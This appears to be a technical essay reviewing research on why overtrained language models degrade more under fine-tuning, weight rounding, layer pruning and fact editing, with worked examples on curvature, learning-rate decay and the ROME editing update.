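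With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. A feature with strength 1 lowers the final loss by 0.5, while a feature with strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns strong features first, so longer training helps until only features below the threshold remain. Each feature it learns after that makes the noisy network worse.

In the model, the fine-tuning task uses the same features as the original task, but with different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength, while an unlearned feature stays at zero. Take a feature whose strength is 1 in the original task and 3 in the new one. If pretraining stopped before the network learned it, the error on the original task is 1² = 1. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning pushes it to 3, and the error is (3 − 1)² = 4. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights can reduce the damage. If the penalty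 stops the feature halfway, at 2, the error on the original task is only 1, but the network has learned only half of the change the new task requires.

The learning rate never decays in this model, so extra training alone is enough to make a network more fragile. The features also don't overlap, since each one changes independently of the others. The network becomes fragile because it has learned more that a disturbance can damage. So progressive sensitivity in a real model is not on its own evidence for premise 4, because damage can grow with training even if features don't interfere with one another.

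### Distance moved and curvature

For small changes, a standard approximation shows what determines the damage in any network. Let θ be the model's weights, L(θ) its loss on ordinary text, and Δ the change to the weights. Then

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly those slopes change. After long training the gradient is small, so the middle term nearly vanishes and

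added loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖² is the curvature in the direction of the change. The damage is half the squared distance times the curvature.

Suppose an edit moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. This adds ½ × 0.1² × 10 = 0.05 nats to the loss. If longer training has doubled the curvature to 20, the same edit adds 0.10 nats. To keep the increase at 0.05, the researcher has to shorten the move by 29%, to about 0.071, and the shorter move may no longer be enough to change the fact.

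Curvature varies widely between directions, so "sharpness" can mean several things. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, reflects the average curvature over all directions and determines the damage from random noise. Someone editing a model needs to know the curvature in the direction of the edit, which neither measure gives. Editing methods often choose that direction to avoid changing other facts, and the curvature there could stay low while the average rises.

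Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took. They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. With AdamW, the standard training algorithm, curvature in that direction rose with the number of pretraining tokens. This measurement is more relevant than an average over random directions, though fine-tuning on a large collection of code is much less selective than editing one fact.

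The curvature approximation becomes unreliable when the weights change a lot. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, large changes did substantially more damage than it predicts. Watts and colleagues found that it usually predicts too much damage, with the largest errors at high token budgets. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. Curvature is a reasonable guide to the damage from small edits, but it is imprecise for heavy fine-tuning.

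### How learning-rate decay could cause it

There is a good reason to expect curvature to depend on the learning rate. Take a single weight x with loss ½λx², so that the curvature is λ. The gradient is λx, and one training step with learning rate η gives

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Repeated steps bring x closer to the minimum if the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last and x moves away. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises that limit to 200.

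This limit doesn't apply exactly to language models, because they train on random batches with an algorithm that scales each weight's step separately. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process that accounts for random batches. It compares the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while moving quickly along the river. When the rate falls, they settle near the bottom and the loss drops sharply, which is why developers lower the rate.

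Wen and colleagues also suggest that progress along the river comes mainly from predictable tokens, which often involve facts, while the steep sides come from tokens that are hard to predict. In their toy model of word pairs, the network learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant. If the same is true of large models, they learn most of their facts before the learning rate decays.

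Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the effect of learning-rate decay in public checkpoints. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, which both used warmup-stable-decay schedules, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall.

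They then fine-tuned a series of SmolLM3 checkpoints for the same number of steps. The loss of general ability also stayed flat until the decay and then jumped. The change in the model's internal activations, measured by the angle between the main directions of variation before and after fine-tuning, followed the same pattern. SmolLM3 was trained on 3,700 tokens per parameter in total, so the flat phase extended far into overtraining.

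Rofin and colleagues say they "technically cannot claim causality". They didn't set the schedules, and other things can change late in a run. For instance, SmolLM3's developers also changed the mix of training text in stages.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule while training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some models kept a constant learning rate until the end, and others used one of several kinds of decay. Within each comparison, the models saw the same number of tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decay raised sharpness, measured by the trace, to about two or three times its level without decay.

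They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens each. The undecayed model's loss was 0.048 nats higher than the best decayed model's, and its benchmark average was 1.5 points lower. After fine-tuning, its average on a different set of tests was 0.7 points higher. The 8-billion-parameter models, trained on less text, showed the same reversal, with the undecayed model 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. These differences are small, but they show that decay can improve a model on its own while making it a worse starting point for further changes.

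### Flatter models without fewer tokens

If curvature causes the damage, lowering curvature should reduce the damage even when the token count stays the same. Watts and colleagues tested three ways to lower it in more than 80 pretraining runs, with models of 20 to 150 million parameters.

The first was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training toward weights where the loss stays low if they change slightly. SAM uses about twice as much compute per step as ordinary training.

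Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on code. Loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.5 nats in the model trained with AdamW and by 0.1 in the one trained with SAM. They compared the two at the same loss on code, so the SAM model had not simply learned less. Its loss on ordinary text also rose less when they compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, so SAM does not work only by slowing training down. SAM's advantage over AdamW grew as the pretraining budget rose from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens.

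The other two ways used AdamW with a different learning-rate schedule. Raising the peak learning rate reduced the damage, even past the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Shortening the decay also helped. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decay took up the last 20% of training, but the models kept the most general ability after fine-tuning when it took up only the last 5%, the shortest decay tested.

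For a larger test, they started from OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. One copy used the standard method and another used SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost less:

| Change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in damage with SAM |
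|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | none |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

The SAM phase used about 1% as many tokens as the model had already seen, so a developer can remove a fair amount of a heavily trained model's fragility at the end of training without cutting any training text. But most of the damage in this experiment remained, and the 80% reduction comes from a much smaller model, on a task with one of the largest gains.

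### How much each explanation can claim

The results seem to conflict, because sensitivity stays flat over trillions of tokens in SmolLM3 but rises with the token count in the matched runs. The comparisons varied different things:

| Comparison | Pretraining tokens | Learning rate | Sensitivity or sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 and Apertus before decay (Rofin and colleagues) | increase | constant | flat |
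| SmolLM3 and Apertus during decay (Rofin and colleagues) | increase | falls | rises steeply |
| 1-billion-parameter models (Yano and colleagues) | the same | decayed or constant | 2 to 3 times higher with decay |
| 15 to 90 million parameters (Springer and colleagues) | 4 to 128 billion | falls to zero in every run | rises with tokens |
| 60 million parameters, AdamW (Watts and colleagues) | 12 to 192 billion | decays in every run | rises with tokens |

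Within SmolLM3's run, learning-rate decay can account for nearly all of the increase. It could also explain much of OLMo-1B's decline between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, since the learning rate was falling over that period, but we can't tell how much from those checkpoints.

The final learning rate cannot explain the increase between Springer and colleagues' matched runs, because it was zero in every run. The same objection applies to the view that decay alone caused the rise Watts and colleagues found with AdamW. Something about a longer run makes the finished model more sensitive.

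Some of the apparent effect of token count may come from spending longer at a low learning rate. Springer and colleagues stretched the learning-rate schedule to fit each run, so the 128-billion-token model spent 32 times as many steps at low rates as the 4-billion-token model. Watts and colleagues found that a longer decay increases damage even when the total number of tokens is the same.

The results are consistent with each other if a high, constant learning rate keeps sensitivity low however long the run lasts, and sensitivity then rises more after a longer run when the rate falls. In that case, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the increase. Suppose an undecayed model has a curvature of 1 after any amount of training, a decayed one has 3 after a short run, and a decayed one has 6 after a long run. Removing the decay from the long run would remove the whole increase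 of 5, and shortening the run would remove 3 of the 5, or 60%. The shares add up to 160% because the effect of each cause depends on the other.

It is unknown how much of the added sensitivity comes from the token count and how much from the length of the learning-rate decay, but a fairly simple experiment could measure this. A researcher could branch off a single constant-learning-rate run at several token counts and decay the learning rate over the same number of steps in every branch. If the later branches are still more sensitive, extra tokens matter independently of decay length. If all the branches are equally sensitive, the differences between the matched runs came from decay length. I expect the later branches to be somewhat more sensitive, because the linear model gives a reason for this that doesn't depend on decay.

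The flat phase in SmolLM3 is also evidence against premise 4. Fine-tuning didn't do steadily more damage during that phase, although the model was presumably still learning facts. The damage should have grown if more knowledge meant more overlap and more overlap made changes spill over. The evidence is limited to one model and one kind of change, and random variation could hide a slow trend, but it suggests that denser storage isn't the main reason heavily trained models are fragile.

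### When a model runs out of room

In a full model, even the best possible update has to overwrite something, which is a different problem from fragility. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* by pretraining two copies of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuning both on Spanish. Theirs is one of the few experiments with a compute-optimal baseline, which Springer and colleagues' runs lack.

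Fine-tuning penalized each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. The compute-optimal model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained model couldn't do both, because with a weak penalty it learned Spanish but got worse at English, and with a strong penalty it kept its English but didn't reach the target for Spanish.

If the model were sharp and a gentler update could have protected it, the penalty should have helped, so a lack of capacity is the natural explanation. In another experiment that supports this, Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones forgot less. However, they estimated spare capacity from model size and loss and did not measure how much information each model had stored.

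Capacity can't explain everything either. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four models of about 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The copies fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. Copies of the same model have the same capacity, so the difference must come from how they were updated. Marek and colleagues found that the learning rate in pretraining also matters. Among small models trained to the same loss, those pretrained at a higher rate forgot less.

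In larger models, the same kind of penalty removes most of the damage. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on general knowledge, but adding the penalty almost eliminated the loss, so even this heavily trained model could learn something new without forgetting much.

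Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, went back to the OLMo-1B checkpoints that Springer and colleagues had used. Instead of switching directly to the new data, they began with the pretraining objective and gradually shifted the weight to the new one:

J = (1 − α)J_old + αJ_new

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. This reduced the harm from overtraining even though the checkpoints were the same, so a good part of catastrophic overtraining depends on how abruptly the researcher changes the model.

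Capacity should hardly matter when editing a single fact. Storing Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace takes no more information than storing Warsaw, and the new answer replaces the old one. A lack of spare capacity becomes a problem when adding a new language or a large collection of new facts. Most of the danger to an ordinary edit comes from curvature.

### Easy to disturb, hard to change cleanly

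Small changes to a sensitive model's weights have a large effect on its output, so a researcher may need a smaller change to replace Warsaw with Kraków. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to lose old ones.

This also affects how to read the noise experiments, which keep the size of the change fixed, whereas an editor stops once the fact has changed. In the earlier example, doubling the curvature doubled the damage from a move of 0.1. But if the greater sensitivity also means that the fact changes after a move of only 0.071, the damage is 0.05 nats, the same as before the curvature doubled. Progressive sensitivity therefore makes clean edits harder only if the needed change doesn't shrink enough to offset it.

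Longer-trained weights do seem to break more easily under fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues looked for the least damage that each 60-million-parameter model could suffer while reaching a given loss on the new task. In three of the five tasks, further pretraining increased this minimum damage once AdamW models had trained past a certain point. Marek and colleagues also compared models at equal success on the new task, and the overtrained ones had suffered more damage. Both experiments used very small models and broad tasks, so they don't establish what happens when someone edits one fact in a model like Llama 3 8B. A researcher who checks only whether the new answer appears could miss damage elsewhere and conclude that a fragile model is very easy to edit.

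## What pruning and quantization show about spare room in the weights

Developers often compress a trained model so that it costs less to run. They can prune it, which means deleting some of its weights, or quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Both disturb the weights, much as random noise does, and researchers also use them to gauge how much spare room a model has. If a model works as well as before after a quarter of its layers are deleted, those layers were redundant, whereas if every deletion does harm, the model is using its weights densely. So if overtraining packs knowledge more tightly, longer-trained models should lose more performance under the same compression.

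Rounding the weights often does more damage to newer, longer-trained models. But when researchers measured this damage throughout individual training runs, it rose most sharply as the learning rate fell. Comparisons between Llama generations also suggest causes other than the number of training tokens per parameter.

### Deleting weights and rounding them

Pruning methods differ in what they delete and how they choose it, as Malettira, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *TraceNAS*, explain. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Activation-aware pruning also considers how strongly the model uses each weight. One common score multiplies the size of a weight, w, by the typical size of the activation it acts on, x:

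score = |w| × ‖x‖

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and acts on activations of size 0.1, while another is 0.2 and acts on activations of size 2. Multiplying each weight by its activation size gives scores of 0.05 and 0.4. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight because it is smaller, although it contributes eight times as much to the output. Layer pruning removes whole layers, often the ones that change the activations least.

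Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model to a coarse grid. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes

w′ = s × round(w/s)

where s is the spacing of the grid. With 4 bits, the rounded values can be any whole number from −8 to 7, times s. Take four weights of 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. A spacing of 0.1 puts the largest at 7 steps, and the weights become 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. With 3 bits the whole numbers run only from −4 to 3, so the spacing has to grow to 0.23. The weights become 0.70, 0.23, −0.23 and 0, and the third is now almost twice its original size.

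A single very large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the other weights on the same grid. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit spacing would be 1, and the other three weights would all round to zero. Most methods therefore give each small group of weights, typically 128, its own spacing. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, also run sample text through the model to help limit how much rounding changes each layer's output.

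### The case that more tokens make rounding costlier

In 2024, two groups concluded that overtrained models suffer more from quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens and rounded the finished weights with GPTQ. At every model size, the added loss grew with the number of training tokens. They fitted it with

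δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where δ is the added loss, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight and C a constant. By this formula, ten times as many tokens roughly triple the damage, and each bit removed multiplies it by about 5.4. At a fixed model size, going from 20 tokens per parameter to Llama 3 8B's 1,875 would multiply the damage by ten.

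Longer training can then make the rounded model worse. Before rounding, the part of the loss that comes from having finite text shrinks as B/D^0.50 in their fit. The damage from rounding grows as D^0.51. The sum of the two is lowest where their slopes cancel:

0.50 × B/D^0.50 = 0.51 × δ

Because the two exponents are almost equal, extra pretraining starts to increase the rounded model's overall loss once the damage from rounding is about as large as the loss still due to finite text. At 8 bits, reaching this point would take an implausibly large number of tokens, but each bit removed makes that number about five times smaller. Some of the most overtrained models in the experiments had passed this point when rounded coarsely enough.

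Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied larger models by quantizing public Pythia checkpoints. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion tokens of training. Their formula has a different form but almost the same dependence on tokens:

δ = 0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

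They predicted that rounding to 4 bits would raise a 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.2 nats after 4.5 trillion training tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model's after 17 trillion, and a 405-billion-parameter model's after 48 trillion. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens, their formula predicts an increase of 1.1 nats at 4 bits and more than 5 at 3 bits. That training run would be almost 500 times as long as the longest in their data.

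Both groups suggest that longer-trained models make fuller use of their weights. Kumar and colleagues propose that these models compress more information into their weights, though they label their longer discussion of causes speculative. Ouyang and colleagues propose using the damage from rounding to measure how fully trained a model is. They argue that if rounding does no harm, the model has not yet needed the extra precision.

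The Pythia result has the usual weakness of comparing checkpoints from a single training run, since the learning rate fell as the token count rose. Ouyang and colleagues observe that weights change much less between late checkpoints than between early ones, and argue that rounding therefore pushes late weights outside the range they have recently covered. But a falling learning rate also makes weights change less, whatever the model has learned.

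Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each run its own complete learning-rate schedule. They also repeated the test with a different decay shape, though only for the 30-million-parameter model, and the effect remained. But longer training also meant more steps at low learning rates, as in Springer and colleagues' matched runs.

### Rounding damage through a training run

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families to 3 and 4 bits, then measured the percentage by which each checkpoint's loss rose. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the longest training run used 15 trillion tokens.

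SmolLM3-3B gives the clearest result because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage rose quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly flat, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. By then the model had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter. In the OLMo 2 models, the learning rate fell slowly for most of the run and steeply at the end, and the damage also rose slowly, then steeply. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the damage was large and erratic from the beginning, perhaps because of numerical problems, but it also increased as the learning rate fell.

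These are still observations of other people's training runs. For a controlled test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and branched the run at several points, lowering the rate in each branch. The finished models had trained on about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 600 per parameter. Damage rose slightly while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell, but ended at a similar level in every branch.

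This is close to the branching experiment that could separate the effect of extra tokens from that of a longer decay, with rounding as the disturbance. At this model size and over this range of token counts, the extra tokens made little difference. However, the paper describes the decay length inconsistently, so it is unclear whether every branch lowered its learning rate over the same number of steps.

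They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison using models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. When the learning rate fell along a cosine curve throughout each run, damage grew with the token budget, as before. When the rate was constant with a short decay at the end, damage stopped growing in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model.

The smaller model is an important exception. At any token count it has more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the larger one, so damage may begin to grow with training length only at high ratios, or only in very small models. The flat period in SmolLM3 doesn't settle this, because all those checkpoints come from before the learning rate was decayed. A model decayed after 1 trillion tokens might still have been damaged less than one decayed after 10 trillion. There is still no comparison of decayed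 branches that extends to several thousand tokens per parameter.

In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a high peak learning rate produced a model with lower loss and less rounding damage than a schedule that held the rate constant and then lowered it. When the researchers changed only the peak rate, higher rates consistently reduced the damage, in some cases without making the unrounded model worse. They found the same pattern in OLMo-2-7B models trained on 300 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage, but by less.

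Averaging checkpoints can reduce some of the damage from quantization without shortening training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and averaged the weights of the latest five. The averaged model had a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed when all were at full precision, but a lower loss at 3 bits. In the larger OLMo 2 models, whose developers averaged several versions of the final training stage, quantization also damaged the average less than it damaged any of the individual versions.

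These results undermine the proposal to infer how well trained a model is from how much damage rounding its weights causes. By that measure, SmolLM3 would seem only slightly better trained after 10 trillion tokens than after 1 trillion, and then suddenly far better trained during the short decay. An averaged model would seem less trained than the checkpoints it was made from, although it draws on the same training. As with fine-tuning, the phase in which SmolLM3's damage stayed nearly flat is evidence against denser knowledge being the main cause, since only the early rise in damage fits that explanation.

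### Three generations of Llama under the same rounding

Developers usually compress models after training, and newer models do seem more fragile under this kind of compression. *ClusComp* (Liao, Herold and colleagues, 2025) collects results for several quantization methods on Llama 1, 2 and 3. The table converts their perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, into added loss in nats. The last column shows the paper's own method, which splits the weights into short lists, replaces each with the closest of about 65,500 shared lists instead of using a uniform grid, and then adjusts the shared lists to reduce the error.

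| Model | Tokens per parameter | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | Shared lists, about 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 143 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Llama 3 8B loses about twice as much as Llama 2 7B when quantized with GPTQ. Taken alone, this seems to support the 2024 formulas. The formula fitted to Pythia predicts 2.8 times as much damage at 4 bits in the newer model. It overestimates the damage to both models, predicting 0.14 nats for Llama 2 7B and 0.40 for Llama 3 8B, but Ouyang and colleagues use different coefficients for Llama models.

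The other rows don't fit. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on twice as many tokens as Llama 1 7B, yet GPTQ does no more damage to it. Llama 3 70B has fewer tokens per parameter than Llama 2 7B but degrades four times as much at 3 bits. It also degrades twice as much as Llama 3 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Both formulas instead predict that a larger model degrades less at the same token count. Llama 3 70B also degrades more than Llama 3 8B at 4 bits on a second collection of text, C4.

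So the ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't fully explain why the Llama 3 generation is harder to round. Liao and colleagues suspect outlier weights, which stretch the grid as in the example with the weight of 7.0. They found that kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest, rose from Llama 1 to Llama 3 in most layers.

The differences between methods support this explanation. At 4 bits, plain rounding without any sample text adds about seven times as much loss to Llama 3 8B as to Llama 2 7B. GPTQ, which can compensate for some errors, adds a little over twice as much to Llama 3 as to Llama 2. But outliers probably don't explain the whole gap, because the method with shared lists also does more damage to Llama 3. Longer training may also have helped create the outliers, but nobody outside Meta can check this without Llama 3's intermediate checkpoints.

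Llama 3 also has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2, and its tokens cover more text on average. A nat of loss per token therefore doesn't represent quite the same amount of error in the two families. This could affect comparisons between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but not between the two Llama 3 models.

### Removing layers

Layer pruning shows a similar pattern. In *GPTailor*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed 9 of the 32 layers from both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their method searches several fine-tuned versions of a model for the best combination of layers to keep, sometimes merging layers from different versions. The pruned Llama 2 kept 92.2% of the original model's average score on a set of language, reasoning and knowledge tests, while the pruned Llama 3 kept 84.6%.

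A simpler method, ShortGPT, removes the layers that change the activations least. With the same number of layers removed, its best result kept about 80% of the score on Llama 2 and 63% on Llama 3. So the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 also appears with the simpler method, although a better choice of layers makes it much smaller.

These percentages understate the damage because a model can score well above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing. If guessing earned 30 points on average, the models pruned by Su and colleagues would keep about 82% and 71% of their points above 30, and Llama 3 would still lose more.

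Su and colleagues attribute the difference to denser knowledge and more efficient use of parameters in Llama 3, but they didn't test this. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam that includes many factual questions, don't fit this explanation especially well. The Llama 3 version with the best MMLU results scored 66.0 before pruning, and their pruned models scored 62 to 63. Most of the loss was on other tests, such as one on Chinese idioms, where the score fell from 65.5 to between 32 and 34. If the removed layers had held a large share of the model's knowledge, the MMLU score should have fallen further. However, the search used MMLU questions to choose the layers, so it may have protected MMLU performance at the expense of other abilities.

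The architecture also changed between the generations. In Llama 3 8B, groups of attention heads share some of their weights, unlike in Llama 2 7B. Because each shared weight serves several heads, the model might have less spare room however long it was trained. Llama 3 8B also has a larger vocabulary, and the fine-tuned versions available for the search were different. Within the Llama 2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model kept 97.3% of its score after losing 10 of its 40 layers. It is less overtrained than the 7-billion-parameter model, but it is also larger and deeper, so either difference could explain the result.

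Retraining after pruning makes the comparison harder still. Malettira and colleagues cut Llama 2 7B to 2.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B to 4.6 billion, removing 60% of the first model but only about 43% of the second, then trained both on another 20 billion tokens. Each kept about 90% of its average score on eight tests. Those tests didn't include MMLU, where the pruned Llama 3.1 fell from 64.8 to 30.1, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. Another pruning method with the same amount of retraining left a model of the same size at 43.3, so how much knowledge seems expendable depends heavily on the method.

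The best test of overtraining's effect would apply one pruning method, without retraining, to several checkpoints from the same run, including some from before and after the learning rate falls. *Small LLMs* (2026) has a related design, pruning a model pretrained on 200 billion tokens and, for reference, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But it retrains the models afterwards, because it tests whether pruning a large model works better than training a small one from scratch. A heavily trained model could lose more performance when pruned and still recover well, so retraining would hide the larger initial loss.

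### Why a full model can still survive rounding

Even a clean comparison wouldn't measure spare room directly. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. They then rounded a copy with random weights. Rounding changed the weights of both models by about the same relative amount, but the error in the final activations was 5.5 times larger in the random model. If tolerance to rounding measured spare room, the random model should have tolerated it better, because it contains no knowledge.

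The trained model did better because its layers partly cancel one another's errors. Let e be the error a layer inherits from earlier layers and d the error it adds. The squared size of the combined error is

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2e·d

If the two errors point in unrelated directions, the last term is close to zero and the total error grows at every layer. If d tends to point against e, the last term is negative. For example, with an inherited error of size 3 and a new error of size 1, unrelated directions give a total of √10, or 3.16. If the new error points slightly against the inherited one, with a cosine of −0.2, the total is √8.8, or 2.97, which is slightly smaller than the inherited error.

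In the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused, but in the random model it cancelled almost none. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues removed the cancellation from layers 17 to 48 without changing the size of each new error, the relative error at the end of the network nearly tripled.

Tolerance of rounding therefore depends partly on how a model processes errors, which it learns during training. A model could tolerate rounding well or badly whether or not its weights were full of knowledge. Mild quantization also reveals little about capacity because, if a model can store only 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, weights rounded to 4 bits still have enough bits, in principle, to hold all of it.

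Benchmark scores also don't reflect many of the changes. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B's most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text, but its accuracy barely changed. Many of these changes are probably harmless, such as a switch between two equally good words. But to know whether rounding or pruning has affected a particular fact, a researcher has to test that fact.

### Redundant is not the same as readable

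We could measure a model's redundancy perfectly and still know little about whether people can understand it. A telephone directory is easy to read but has almost no redundancy, since deleting any entry loses a number. A network with three copies of every computation would survive a lot of pruning, but it would still be unreadable if each copy were spread over thousands of weights in a pattern nobody could follow.

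Rounding weights or removing layers harms Llama 3 8B more than Llama 2 7B, which suggests that Llama 3 8B has less spare capacity. Yet the *Llama Scope* autoencoders extracted features from every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and Hochman and colleagues found a second working path for most of the facts they tested in it. A model can therefore have several routes to an answer without having layers that can be removed harmlessly, because each layer may be a backup for some facts and essential for others.

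Less redundancy could make a model harder or easier to edit. With fewer spare weights, a change to one fact is more likely to affect something else. But a model with fewer backup copies of a fact also has fewer ways to restore the old answer, so an edit might hold better. Compression experiments can't show which effect is larger, because they disturb far more of the model than an edit does.

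## Are facts in heavily trained models harder to rewrite?

On the standard tests, edits succeed about as often in Llama 3 8B as in GPT-J, which was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. Compared with edits to GPT-J, edits to Llama 3 damage related facts more, but edits to Qwen2.5, another heavily trained model, damage them less. The ranking of the models also changes with the editing method, so the number of training tokens is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences.

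### How one edit spills onto other facts

Most locate-then-edit methods build on ROME, which comes from the same 2022 paper as causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, in one feed-forward layer. The layer's first matrix turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, the key k. W, the second matrix, turns the key into the layer's output, the value v = Wk. At the last token of Marie Curie's name, the key identifies her and the value encodes the information retrieved about her.

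To move Curie's birthplace to Kraków, the researcher first uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer Kraków when it replaces the layer's normal output. The second step changes W so that Curie's key, k*, produces v*. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive this change in full. ROME treats W as a memory that already maps a large set of keys, K, to their values, V, with the smallest possible squared error. At that minimum,

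WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error but also satisfy W′k* = v* exactly. The extra condition adds one term, with an unknown vector u:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + uk*ᵀ

Let C stand for KKᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = uk*ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + uk*ᵀC⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by k* and setting the result to v* gives u = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The change to W is a column times a row, which is why researchers call it a rank-one edit.

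Any other subject, with key k_j, passes through the same matrix. Its value changes by

W′k_j − Wk_j = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the change the researcher wanted for Curie, and the fraction is the share of it that also reaches the other subject. Suppose C is the identity matrix, both keys have length 1 and their overlap k*ᵀk_j is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.1, so the other subject's value moves a tenth as far as Curie's, in the same direction. A shift that small will rarely change an answer, but shifts from many edits accumulate. After 100 edits with this overlap, the total shift is as large as ten full edits if the individual shifts all point the same way, and about as large as one full edit (√100 × 0.1) if they point in unrelated directions.

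C steers the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose keys have only two entries, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal because text uses the first entry far more. Curie's key is (1, 1). Using C cuts the share of the edit that spills onto a subject with key (1, 0) from 50% to about 1%, but raises the share for a subject with key (0, 1) from 50% to 99%. ROME's protection of common keys can therefore expose rare ones to more of the edit, and long training is most likely to add rare facts.

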